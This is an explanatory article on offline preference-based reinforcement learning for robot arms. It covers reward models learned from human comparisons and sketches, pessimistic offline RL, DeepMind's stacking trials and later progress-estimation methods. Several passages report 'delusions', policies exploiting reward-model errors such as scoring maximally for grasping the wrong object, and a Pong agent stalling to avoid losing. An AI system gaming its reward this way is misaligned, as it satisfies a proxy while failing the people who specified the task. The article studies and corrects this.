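# Offline preference-based reinforcement learning from annotated stored experience

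## Learning a task from recordings and human judgements

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning teaches a machine a new task using a fixed collection of recorded behaviour and some human judgements about which parts of that behaviour are better. The agent (the program that will choose the machine's actions) does not act in the world during training. The method combines the older methods of preference-based reinforcement learning, which replaces a hand-written score with human comparisons, and offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed dataset.

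*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) describes more than 400 hours of robot experience collected at the AI company DeepMind. The recordings include video from several cameras, readings from the arm's own sensors, and the commands that moved it. Some came from people steering the arm by remote control, and the rest came from scripts, random motion and previously trained programs. If the laboratory now wants the arm to stack a green object on a red one, it can draw on recorded grasps, lifts and failed attempts at both. But none of the recordings are scored for how much they help with stacking, because many were made during work on other tasks. Unlike a video game, stacking blocks has no built-in score, so somebody has to supply one.

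### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give the standard definitions in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. A *state* $s$ describes the situation at one moment, such as where the arm and the objects are. In practice, camera images are often used in its place. An *action* $a$ is the command sent at that moment, and a *transition* consists of a state, the action taken there and the state $s'$ that followed. A *trajectory* is the chain of transitions in one recorded run, and a *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory. The *store* is the whole fixed collection of trajectories.

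A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and training aims to find a good one. The source of the stored data is also treated as a policy, called the *behaviour policy*, even when it was a mix of human operators and scripts. Running a policy in the real environment or a simulator is called a *rollout* and creates a new trajectory.

The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is a number for a single step. The *return* adds up the rewards along a trajectory, shrinking later ones by a *discount* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and RL looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

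$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away has 0.37 times the weight of the same reward now. For a robot that receives ten commands a second, 100 steps take ten seconds.

Finally, the *value function* $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. It obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

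$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\right]$$

The value of an action, $Q$, is its immediate reward $r$ plus the discounted value of whatever the policy does next. Many RL algorithms learn $Q$ by taking a transition, computing this sum from their current estimates, and moving the estimate for the action taken towards the result. The laboratory's recordings contain no $r$, so the reward has to be inferred from human judgements. They may also contain no example of the next action $a'$ that the new policy would choose, which causes most of the difficulty of offline training.

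### Judging fresh behaviour, and judging old behaviour

Researchers first trained deep RL agents from human comparisons in a setting where new behaviour was easy to generate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed tasks, such as scrambling an egg, for which a person can recognise success but would struggle to write a reward. Its system ran three processes at once. In the first, the agent acted in a simulator and improved its policy against the current *reward model*, a network that outputs a reward for each step. The second showed a person pairs of clips from these new rollouts, each one to two seconds long, and the person picked the better clip, called a tie or declined to compare. The third refitted the reward model to all the answers so far.

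Annotation took little human time. Annotators spent three to five seconds on an average pair, and with about 700 comparisons, agents performed nearly as well on a set of simulated robot tasks as agents trained by ordinary RL with the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

This all relied on a steady supply of new rollouts. When a policy found a silly way to score well on the reward model, a person soon saw clips of the behavior and could mark them down. Christiano and colleagues tested training without that correction by collecting every comparison at the start, and the results were poor. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies. The researchers concluded that people generally have to give feedback throughout training rather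 than all at once beforehand.

The offline setting departs from that advice by design. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) define a problem in which the agent receives a static dataset of trajectories made of states, actions and next states, with no rewards. The data may come from random motion, many different policies or demonstrations of many different tasks. The agent has no access to the environment, but a person will answer a small number of *queries*, each a pair of segments from the dataset. The goal is a policy with the highest expected return under the true reward, which the agent never observes.

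The Pong result is probably less worrying for this plan than it looks. The early comparisons in that experiment covered the play of a policy that was still unskilled, and the policy could then move far from anything a person had judged. In the offline setting, the annotator can judge segments from anywhere in the store, and the training method (as explained below) keeps the policy close to the stored experience. Some risk remains, because nobody sees the new policy misbehave until training is over. Cabi and colleagues kept a slow version of the online loop. They trained without using the robot, ran the resulting policy, annotated the episodes in which it exploited mistakes in the reward model, and trained again, typically two or three times per task.

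### From store to policy

The standard procedure has six steps. The table shows which steps involve a person and which would require new rollouts if learning were online.

| Step | What happens offline | A person's work? | Fresh rollouts if done online? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | The laboratory gathers its old trajectories | Sometimes, in operating the robot | Yes; offline, they lie in the past |
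| Queries | A program picks pairs of stored segments | No | Yes, to film the current policy |
| Labels | An annotator watches both segments and picks the better | Yes | No |
| Reward model | A network learns to predict the answers | No | No |
| Relabelling | The network assigns a reward to every stored transition | No | Yes; the network scores new steps as they occur |
| Offline RL | An algorithm trains a policy on the relabelled store | No | Yes, usually in very large numbers |

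Replaying old segments removes the need for rollouts at the query step because, as Shin and colleagues point out, the robot has already performed and recorded them. Comparing two new behaviours would mean performing both, with whatever risk that carries, or building a simulator accurate enough to show them.

An annotator may judge only a few hundred pairs of short clips, a tiny part of the 400 hours. Relabelling uses the reward model to extend those judgements to the rest, but this also spreads the model's mistakes. Because labelling takes time and money, some research, such as *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), focuses on choosing the pairs whose labels will be most informative for the reward model. The six steps are still the usual recipe. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) says that existing methods typically follow the same sequence,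 then proposes replacing part of it.

### How a comparison becomes a reward

An annotator compares two segments and gives a *preference label*, choosing one segment or a tie. RL, however, needs a numerical reward for every step. The usual way to derive these rewards from preference labels is with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. The Elo rating system in chess is related, and uses the gap between two players' ratings to give the odds of a win.

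Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sums of the reward model's outputs over the steps of two segments $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$. The model assumes that a person prefers the first with probability

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

Equal sums give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches certainty as the gap widens. Training adjusts the network to make the actual answers likely, by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*, averaged over all labelled pairs:

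$$L = -\left[\, y \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1-y) \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \,\right]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the annotator preferred the first segment, 0 for the second and 0.5 for a tie.

If the network's rewards sum to 3.0 for the first segment of a pair and 2.0 for the second, the gap is 1.0 and the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. The loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ if the annotator prefers the first segment and $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$ if the annotator prefers the second. Training widens the gap in the first case and narrows it in the second. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so labels with a low predicted probability change the reward model most. If the annotator marks a tie, the loss is 0.81, and training can reduce it to 0.69 by making the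 two sums equal.

The formula uses only the difference between the two segments' summed rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes no prediction for segments of equal length. Comparisons therefore don't determine the reward's zero point, and Christiano and colleagues normalized their learned rewards to an average of zero. A label also contains no information about which step made a segment better. If the rewards in a 20-step clip sum to 3.0, the network could spread that total evenly across the steps or assign all of it to the moment of the grasp. Training one network on all the labelled segments narrows the possibilities, because some segments contain the grasp without the rest of the clip.

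Under the model, people also almost never choose wrongly when the gap is large, but real annotators sometimes do. With the plain formula, one accidental wrong answer on a pair with a gap of 10 adds a loss of about 10, enough to distort the fit. Christiano's group assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the loss from any single answer at about 3.

### Why ordinary RL fails on fixed data, and what pessimism does

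Many RL algorithms that can learn from old data fail badly offline, even when the reward model is good and every stored transition carries a reward. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, sets the target value of a transition to $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, where the maximum runs over all possible next actions, including those never tried in that state. The network extrapolates values for the untried actions, some too low and some too high, and the maximum picks the high ones. If the three recorded actions in some state are worth about 5 and the network assigns 9 to an unrecorded one, the target uses 9, and the error spreads to earlier states through the recursion. An online agent would try the action, get a worse result than predicted and correct the estimate, but an offline agent cannot. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) isolated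 the effect by training two agents at the same time, with the same algorithm and on the same growing dataset, while only one of them chose the actions that filled it. The passive agent did far worse in every trial. Levine and colleagues describe how performance over a long training run rises at first and then collapses. A bigger dataset does not generally prevent the collapse, so it is not ordinary overfitting.

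The remedy is *pessimism*, which means lowering the estimated value of uncertain actions. Online algorithms often raise these values so that the agent tries the actions, but *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that pessimism is the sound approach offline. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) present a well-known version in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They add a penalty to the usual training error, equal to the average value of the actions that the new policy favours minus the average value of the actions in the data. Minimising it lowers the first average and holds up the second, so an unrecorded action cannot keep a high value through extrapolation alone. They prove that with a heavy enough penalty the estimated value of the policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. Other methods get a similar effect by restricting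 the policy to actions like those in the store. All of these methods make the agent cautious, so an excellent action looks bad if it is missing from the data. Pessimism therefore works only as well as the store's *coverage*, the extent to which it contains the states and actions that a good policy would visit.

### Why people work offline, and how the work began

In some fields, safety is the strongest reason to learn from stored data. Levine and colleagues observe that clinicians would find it hard to trust even a fully trained policy with a patient, and that trying out a partly trained one would be unacceptable, whereas records of past treatment already exist. In robotics, Cabi and colleagues mention wear and tear, and that a real robot cannot run faster than real time, while a simulated game can fit years of play into a day. Stored data can also be reused for each new task, though it needs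 new annotations, and skills recorded for different purposes may combine. For example, a cooking robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers has much of what it needs to make one with onions and carrots.

In DeepMind's 2019 work, annotators drew *reward sketches*, curves over a video that show perceived progress towards the goal. The team then trained policies on the relabelled data using offline RL, which was called *batch RL* at the time. They used no special correction for unrecorded actions, yet the policies worked on real robots, which is surprising given the failures described above. The breadth of the data may explain this, since data with a lot of random motion leaves fewer actions untried. Levine and colleagues note that uncorrected algorithms can do very well on data from a purely random policy.

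Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, combined the comparison method of 2017 with existing offline RL algorithms, drawing the pairs to be compared from stored data. Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reward*, credit that paper as the first attempt at offline preference-based RL. In one of the 2021 paper's demonstrations, the stored data contained only the journeys of a simulated point-like robot between random positions on a small grid. A person compared short pieces of those journeys, preferring anticlockwise movement, and the trained policy circled the grid anticlockwise. No stored trajectory contained a complete circuit, but the learned reward led the algorithm to join pieces of separate journeys into one.

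## Reward sketching on a large store of robot experience

The point robot of 2021 only had to join journeys across a small grid, whereas DeepMind's robot arm had to do the same kind of joining with real blocks and cloth, using camera images. Cabi and colleagues describe the whole process, from the storage system to the trials on the arm, so their work is a good model of the procedure as well as an early example. They released a first version of the paper in 2019 and published it at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2020.

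### A searchable store

The arm works over a basket 35 cm square. Ten times a second it receives a command of seven numbers, six for the movement and rotation of the gripper and one for opening or closing the fingers. Three cameras around the cage and three on the wrist film everything, and all of it is stored in a system called NeverEnding Storage, whatever the purpose or quality of the behaviour.

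Unusually, the system indexes each trajectory in a relational database, which records the date, the policy that produced the trajectory, and any labels or reward sketches. With a single query, a researcher can retrieve all the episodes from one month in which a person steered the arm, or all those in which an agent tried to stack objects. Finding these recordings by hand would be impractical, because the store holds more than 400 hours of video and researchers occasionally add new tasks.

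The experiments used two parts of the store. One holds 193 hours of work with red, green and blue rigid objects, and the other holds 191 hours with a soft ball, a rope and a cloth. A script called the "random watcher", which moves the gripper to random places and opens and closes it at random times, produced 71 hours of the rigid-object data and 32 hours of the soft-object data. In these recordings the gripper mostly moves through empty air, though it sometimes pushes or picks up an object.

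For a new task, an operator first steers the arm through some examples, most of them successful. The rigid-object data contains only about 600 complete human demonstrations of lifting or stacking. About 15% of human demonstrations end with the task unfinished.

### Drawing the reward

To annotate an episode, a person moves a cursor through the video and draws a curve below it. The height of the curve at each frame, from 0 to 1, is the perceived progress towards the goal. A green band at the top marks frames in which the task is complete. In an episode of stacking a green block on a red one, the curve might stay near 0 while the gripper wanders, climb as it closes on the green block, fall if the block slips, and enter the band once the block rests on the red one.

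The team sketched 1,201 episodes for stacking, 894 for lifting the green object and 585 for lifting the cloth. These were between 1.6% and 3.2% of the episodes in the relevant part of the store. One annotator can cover hundreds of frames a minute. An episode has 200 frames, so at 300 frames a minute the stacking episodes would take about 13 hours.

A curve also provides a lot of information for the effort it takes to draw. For a 200-frame episode, it implies a comparison between the frames in each of 19,900 pairs, whereas a person who compares two clips provides only one comparison. The 19,900 comparisons are far from independent, since they all come from a single hand movement.

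Annotators largely agreed about which moments in an episode were better than others, but they were often inconsistent about the overall scale. This is to be expected, because only the green band in the interface has a fixed meaning. A gripper holding the block is clearly further along than one hovering over it, but the task doesn't set an exact value for hovering. If one annotator draws the hover at 0.3 and another at 0.5, a network trained to reproduce these values will predict about 0.4, which matches neither sketch.

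### Two losses for one curve

Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the reward model mainly on order. Let $s(x)$ be the sketched height at frame $x$ and $r(x)$ the model's output. For two frames $x_t$ and $x_q$ of the same episode, the ranking loss is

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\{0,\; r(x_t) - r(x_q) + 0.1\} \quad \text{when } s(x_q) - s(x_t) > 0.2,$$

and zero otherwise. If the annotator drew $x_q$ more than 0.2 higher than $x_t$, the model has to put it at least 0.1 higher. Once it does, the loss is zero and training leaves the pair alone. This shape is called a *hinge loss*. The Bradley–Terry loss, by contrast, keeps rewarding a wider gap.

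Order alone would not tell the agent when the task is finished, so a second hinge loss ties the top of the scale to the green band:

$$L_{\text{success}} = \begin{cases} \max\{0,\; 0.9 - r(x)\} & \text{when } s(x) > 0.85 \\ \max\{0,\; r(x) - 0.7\} & \text{when } s(x) < 0.85 \end{cases}$$

Successful frames must score at least 0.9 and all others at most 0.7. The total loss is $L_{\text{rank}} + 10\,L_{\text{success}}$.

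Suppose an annotator draws the hover at 0.3 and the grasp at 0.7, and the model predicts 0.50 and 0.55. The sketched gap of 0.4 is large enough for the ranking term to apply. The model orders the frames correctly, but its gap is 0.05 instead of the required 0.1, so the ranking term is $0.50 - 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.05$. The success term is zero because both frames are unsuccessful and both predictions are below 0.7. Suppose another frame, with the green block resting on the red one, is sketched at 0.95 and predicted at 0.80. The prediction is 0.10 below the required 0.9, and with a weight of 10 this adds 1.0 to the loss, twenty times the ranking term. Errors about whether the task is complete therefore affect training much more than errors about progress.

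The ranking loss removes most of the effect of annotators using different scales. An annotator who draws the hover at 0.1 and the grasp at 0.5 gives the model the same training signal as one who draws them at 0.3 and 0.7. Scale still matters somewhat, because an annotator whose whole curve spans less than 0.2 contributes no ranked pairs.

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar combination. Annotators mark events such as a cup slipping from the gripper, and a squared hinge loss trains the model to predict lower progress after the slip than before it. The numerical scale comes from elapsed time in successful runs. In tests, policies learned better with both kinds of supervision than with either alone. This supports the decision to combine order with an anchor, although those policies learned online.

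### Training on the whole store

Once trained, the reward model labels every frame in the store, including those from other tasks. It has no memory and uses only the current camera images and arm sensor readings. Its estimate of progress is used directly as the reward. An agent that finishes early collects a reward near 1 at every remaining step, so the return favours speed even though the annotators sketched only progress. This may partly explain why the trained arm stacked blocks faster than a human operator in some episodes.

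The team drew 75% of each training batch from the whole store and 25% from data specific to the task. If they had sampled episodes evenly from the store, most of each batch would have had little to do with the task. For example, a new task with 4 hours of recordings in a 400-hour store would supply 1% of each batch.

The learning algorithm resembles D4PG and has two networks. The *critic* estimates the return that follows an action, and the *actor* is the policy, which outputs an action for the current observations. Training shifts the actor's output in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. The algorithm does not constrain the actor to stay near the recorded actions, so it has no built-in pessimism.

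The critic is *distributional*, meaning it predicts a probability for each level of return instead of only the average. If a grasp leads to a return of 100 half the time and 0 the other half, an ordinary critic learns to predict 50, while a distributional one learns that 100 and 0 are equally likely. Cabi and colleagues chose this type partly because it had worked well on Atari games learned from stored data. It helped a lot in their experiments too, though they don't explain why it should help so much offline.

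### The trials and what ten attempts can establish

The researchers tested the lifting and stacking policies on the real arm under three conditions. The *normal* condition used plain rectangular green blocks, common in the training data, with large red objects near the centre. The *hard* condition used more varied objects, with smaller red ones in scattered places, and the *unseen* condition used green objects that had never appeared in training. Each condition had 10 fixed starting positions, and a human operator judged success. The team also trained some comparison policies with the same reward model but parts of the data missing, and others with an ordinary critic.

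| Task | Training set-up | Normal | Hard | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift green | Full method | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Lift green | Without random-motion data | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| Lift green | Only lifting data | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lift green | Ordinary critic | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Stack green on red | Full method | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Stack green on red | Without random-motion data | 50% | 30% | 30% |
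| Stack green on red | Only stacking data | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Stack green on red | Ordinary critic | 20% | 0% | 0% |

For the cloth, the policy succeeded in 74% of 50 trials with random starting positions.

Ten trials per cell give only a rough estimate of a policy's true success rate. The exact 95% confidence interval is 44% to 97% for 8 successes out of 10, and 19% to 81% for 5 out of 10. The cloth result, based on 50 trials, has a much narrower interval of roughly 60% to 85%.

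The most quoted comparison in the table is probably the weakest. Without random-motion data, the success rate for lifting unseen objects fell from 50% to 20%, a difference of three trials out of ten. Two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about one time in four. Across both tasks and all conditions, there were 35 successes in 60 trials with the random data and 28 in 60 without it. The direction is consistent, and it is plausible that aimless motion helps, but chance could also produce a gap of that size.

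The other two comparisons are reliable. Policies trained only on data from their own task succeeded in 1 of 60 trials, those with an ordinary critic in 8, and those trained with the full method in 35. It is less clear why the task-only policies did so badly, because they had much less data as well as less varied data. The lifting data covers 41 hours and the rigid-object data 193. Cabi and colleagues credit the diversity of the full store, which fits earlier findings on training with narrow data. A fair test of that explanation would compare 41 hours of lifting with 41 hours of mixed recordings.

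These calculations also don't account for chance variation between training runs. A second policy trained the same way from different random starting weights might do noticeably better or worse.

### Delusions and their repair

In the early rounds, the policies often learned behaviour that the reward model scored highly but no person would want. The team called these errors *delusions*, and they are an instance of reward over-optimisation. They arise because the reward model is trained on sketches of only some situations and has to extrapolate to the rest. A policy trained to maximise the model's output tends to end up where the extrapolated reward is too high.

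The team corrected delusions through rounds of retraining, usually two or three per task. In each round, a person drew a low curve where the model had given a high reward. The team then added the new sketches to the old ones, retrained the reward model, and used it to relabel the store for the next policy.

The losses weaken this repair when the robot does something useless for a whole episode. An accurate sketch of that episode is a flat line near zero. No two frames differ by more than 0.2 in their sketched values, so the ranking loss has no effect, and the success loss only requires a score of at most 0.7. Because no term in the loss compares frames across episodes, a useless behaviour could in theory keep a reward of 0.65 while a sound approach to the block in another episode gets 0.4. Sketches of similar frames in other episodes will usually lower the useless behaviour's score.

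The stacking agents from three successive rounds trained on about 82%, 94% and 100% of the data the team eventually collected. In typical episodes, the first agent picked up the green block and dropped it, the second tried to stack it, and the third succeeded. Both the reward model and the store had improved between rounds, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

Each policy trained entirely offline, but the workflow as a whole was not offline, since each round added new episodes to the store. The team also trained several agents in parallel and briefly tried the most promising ones on the robot before choosing among them. The success rates in the table come from policies that benefited from both the new episodes and the robot trials, neither of which is possible with a fixed store, such as a set of old hospital records.

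The same paper includes an experiment without offline learning. A policy learned to insert a USB key into a computer port from scratch on the robot, with no old data, while a person kept refining the reward model. The reward model started from 100 sketched demonstrations, and the annotator added about 65 more sketches during training. The success rate passed 80% within 8 hours, on average over three repetitions. The task is much narrower than stacking, with starting positions inside a 6 cm cube and episodes of 15 seconds, so this doesn't show that online learning takes fewer resources in general. But for a short task with a robot free all day, a large store may not be worth building.

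### Learning the reward from a few dozen episodes

Sketching a thousand episodes for every new task is still a lot of work. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) asked how few annotated episodes would be enough if the reward model also learned from the unannotated ones. They used a simulated arm with four tasks, including putting an object in a box and stacking a banana, and about 8,000 stored episodes per task. Only 28, 16, 19 and 47 successful episodes for the four tasks had annotations, which marked each frame as solved or unsolved.

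Their best method for these labels rests on an assumption that is plainly false. It treats every frame of every unannotated episode as unsolved, although some of those episodes succeed. A short calculation shows why this can work. Let $p_E(x)$ be how often a frame appears in the annotated episodes and $p_U(x)$ how often it appears in the rest. Minimising the combined cross-entropy loss gives a solved frame the score

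$$r(x) = \frac{p_E(x)}{p_E(x) + p_U(x)}$$

and an unsolved frame the score 0. If solved frames are five times as common in the annotated successes as in the unannotated mass, they get $5/6 \approx 0.83$. The false labels pull the score below 1, but solved frames still come out well above unsolved ones, and an agent can learn from that. Meanwhile, the reward model has seen thousands of unannotated episodes and has less room for delusions about them.

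Policies trained on this reward performed nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true reward in all four tasks. A reward model trained only on the annotated frames did much worse, and rarely matched the original model even with eight times as many annotations. With 200 to 300 successful episodes, the researchers did not need frame labels. They marked whole episodes as successful and guessed that the reward begins after a certain time. They then refined the guess by training two models on separate halves of the data and using each to correct the labels for the other's half.

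On a real robot with human annotators, the saving is probably smaller than a drop from 1,201 annotated episodes to 16. The simulator supplied the labels, so they contained no human error, and the tasks had a clear yes-or-no reward.

In a supplementary experiment in the same paper, Konyushkova and colleagues ran D4PG, the algorithm used in the 2019 system, on their own data. They compared it with a more cautious algorithm that imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those the critic rates highly. With the true reward, D4PG did reasonably well on two tasks and poorly on the others. With a learned reward, it failed on all four, while the cautious algorithm still did well. They suggest that errors in the reward do less damage when they can only change the weight of recorded actions. The 2019 results may therefore have involved some luck with the algorithm, or owed a great deal to the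 varied store of experience and the repeated repair of the reward.

### Progress models since 2025

Many robotics groups now train models that estimate progress from video. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, places reward sketching among the methods that depend most on people. Human labels capture things that a clock or a sensor would miss, such as whether a grasp is stable, but the survey describes dense annotation as costly, subjective and hard to scale. Newer systems mostly no longer ask people for numerical labels.

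In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked annotators only to mark where each subtask begins and ends. Their method scores progress by giving each subtask its average share of the total time across all videos. If flattening a T-shirt before folding it takes 40% of the time on average, the score always rises by 0.4 during flattening, however long it takes in a given video. Using elapsed time as the score would be simpler, but people take very different amounts of time to flatten a shirt, so the same flat shirt could score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

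The researchers used the resulting model to score 200 hours of stored folding demonstrations, then trained a policy by weighted imitation instead of RL. The policy copies recorded actions, with each short sequence weighted by how much the predicted progress rises over it. Sequences that lose progress get zero weight. Because the method has no critic, it doesn't produce inflated values for untried actions. Starting from a flat shirt, the policy succeeded in 10 of 12 trials, compared with 1 of 12 for plain imitation of the same data. From a crumpled shirt, it succeeded in 8 of 12, compared with none. With a weaker progress model, successes fell to 6 of 12 from flat and 3 of 12 from crumpled, so the quality of the labels mattered.

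Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ARM*, simplified the annotation further by asking annotators only whether a short interval shows progress, regress or no change. In a study with five annotators, a person labelled 250 samples this way in an eight-hour shift, compared with 100 by marking subtasks. A model trained on the labels then scored 972 stored episodes of towel folding, and weighted imitation raised success from 62.1% to 99.4%. Part of the gain came from a change in the weighting scheme, since the new labels reached 92.3% with the scheme from *SARM*. The *SARM* labels reached 78.5% with that same scheme.

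Annotation time depends a lot on the details, however. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, timed 12 annotators and found the opposite order. Per minute of video, marking subtasks took 1.1 minutes, marking action quality took 1.4, doing both took 1.5, and giving numerical scores took 2.6. Reviewers accepted 90% of the combined annotations without changes, against 76% of the numerical ones. This is the closest to a direct test of sketching against its successors, although the annotators did not give their scores by drawing curves in the 2019 interface.

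One reward model can also now serve many tasks. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, combining progress labels on good demonstrations with comparisons between whole trajectories. For two new tasks, they used the model without any further annotation to label a mixture of expert and clumsy recordings with rewards, then trained policies by offline RL. On average, these policies had 2.4 times the success rate of those trained with the best alternative reward.

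*Grana* takes a similar approach. Its model scored 50 stored attempts at one new task and 45 at another. Offline RL on those attempts then succeeded in 65.0% of 20 trials on the first task and 66.7% of 12 trials on the second, compared with 50.0% and 41.7% for the best competing rewards. Each gap is three successes, so the same caution applies as with the DeepMind trials.

$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (2025) is a large policy from the company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Training it takes even less annotation, since a person only labels each episode as a success or failure. A value network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and each stored action gets a tag according to whether it did better than expected. The policy trains on all the data with the tags attached, and at run time it receives the "better" tag as an input.

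Like the DeepMind team, these researchers alternate between offline training and new trials on the robot. The trials more than doubled the number of successful espressos and folded garments per hour. In a test on one fault, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down, two rounds of 600 new episodes produced a policy that succeeded 97% of the time.

*SARM*, *ARM* and *Grana* each relabel recordings of the task the policy is to learn, and none of them tests whether 71 hours of random motion or a year of unrelated work would help. The main point of NeverEnding Storage was to find value in unrelated recordings, and the strongest evidence that they have value is still a few entries in a table from 2019.

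Delusions, however, are still common. Liang and colleagues found that a competing general reward model often gave its maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, and a policy trained online on that reward learned the wrong behaviour. *ARS* (2026) reports the same fault in several reward models, even in simple pick-and-place scenes. With a general model, nobody has sketched rewards for the new policy's mistakes, so somebody still has to look for them.

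### Tasks that a progress curve does not fit

Cabi and colleagues list several limits of their method. People remain part of the training loop, which costs money, and the policies are still sensitive to large changes in the set-up. Sketching suits tasks where a person can reliably say which of two moments is better. Walking is a poor fit because the leg returns to the same position with every stride, so a curve that keeps rising would have to give different heights to identical images. Tasks where speed matters are also hard, because a frame from a careful pour can look exactly like one from a careless pour.

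Repetition is also a problem in ordinary manipulation. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that must pick up several objects in turn. The first and second picks look almost the same but belong at different points on the curve, and a model without memory of earlier steps may score them alike. Zhang and colleagues list this as unsolved, along with the uneven pace of real work, where a long, careful alignment can look like no progress.

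*Grana* deals with part of this by giving the model a list of subtasks and frames from different times. If a robot has finished six of nine subtasks and is halfway through the seventh, the score is 6.5/9. If it drops the screw it was inserting, the score returns to 6/9. Cao and colleagues note that the formula assumes the earlier subtasks remain complete. If the wing of the model aeroplane comes loose while the robot is inserting the screw, the score will be too high unless the model detects this and goes back to the wing subtask.

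## Choosing how people annotate the recordings

The best question to ask annotators depends on the task and on the stored recordings. A progress curve is a poor fit for walking, but a person who watches two clips of a walking robot can usually say which walk is better. If every recorded attempt fails, annotators cannot mark a moment of success.

### What each form of judgement provides

| Form | What the reward model learns | Human time | Where it works badly |
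|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Which of two segments should have the higher total reward | A few seconds per pair of short clips | Pairs that differ in several ways, such as one fast and one careful |
| Ranked list | The order of many segments, and roughly how far apart they are | About two pairwise answers per segment | Judgements that go in circles, with A over B, B over C and C over A |
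| Rating | The band in which a segment's total reward should fall | One viewing and one decision per segment | Groups of annotators who use the scale differently |
| Success label | Which episodes reached the goal | One answer per episode | Stores with few successes, and tasks where the manner matters |
| Marked moments | When something important happened | Slightly longer than the video itself | Continuous activities without distinct events, such as running |

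Pairwise choice is the most common form in research, but each answer carries little information because the label is the same whether the losing robot walks slightly worse or falls over. One remedy is to ask annotators how much better the winner is. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual loss can handle these answers without modification, using a label of 0.75 for a slight preference instead of 1.

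A small number of success labels can produce many preference pairs. If an annotator finds 50 successes and 50 failures among 100 episodes, ranking every success above every failure gives 2,500 ordered pairs. But none of these pairs compares two failures, so they don't teach the reward model that nearly stacking a block is better than knocking it off the table.

Researchers disagree about how much effort ratings take. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, say that finer judgements take more effort to collect than three-way answers (better, worse or equal). Yuan and colleagues say that rating one clip can be less demanding than comparing two. In the *Grana* timings, numerical scores took annotators longer than any other form.

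Failed attempts are the hardest to label with numbers. In a successful demonstration, progress can be labelled as rising from 0 to 1 with time, but in a failed attempt it may go up and down several times. Liang and colleagues therefore added comparisons to their progress labels. They made these without annotators by pairing successes with failures, correct behaviour with behaviour for a different instruction, and normal videos with partly rewound ones. They tested the model on robots and scenes outside the training data, and measured how well its scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The model scored 0.31 with progress labels alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 when the training data also included failed attempts.

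Yuan and colleagues tested two less common forms of annotation. In simulated mazes, annotators marked key moments such as turns, and a network learned to predict the nearest key state, which the policy received as a subgoal. The average score rose from 60 to 132 in a medium maze and from 97 to 151 in a large one, though results varied widely between the three training runs. For a walking robot, annotators compared each pair of clips on five attributes, including speed, torso height and how human the movement looked. The trained policy could then change its speed or height on request. Separate questions are useful when one clip is faster and the other is steadier, because a single answer wouldn't show the trade-off.

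### Building a ranked list from ordinary answers

LiRE, a method from Choi and colleagues, uses ordinary three-way comparisons to build a list of segments ranked from worst to best. It places a new segment by having an annotator compare it with the one in the middle of the list. If the new segment is better, the search continues in the better half of the list, and if it is worse, in the worse half. If the annotator calls a tie, the two segments form a group and the search stops.

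In a list of eight, the second segment needs one answer, the third and fourth need up to two each, and the last four need up to three each, for a maximum of 17 answers. The finished list yields 28 ordered pairs, compared with 17 from the same number of separate queries. No method can guarantee a full order with fewer than 16 answers, because eight segments have 40,320 possible orders and 15 better-or-worse answers can distinguish only 32,768.

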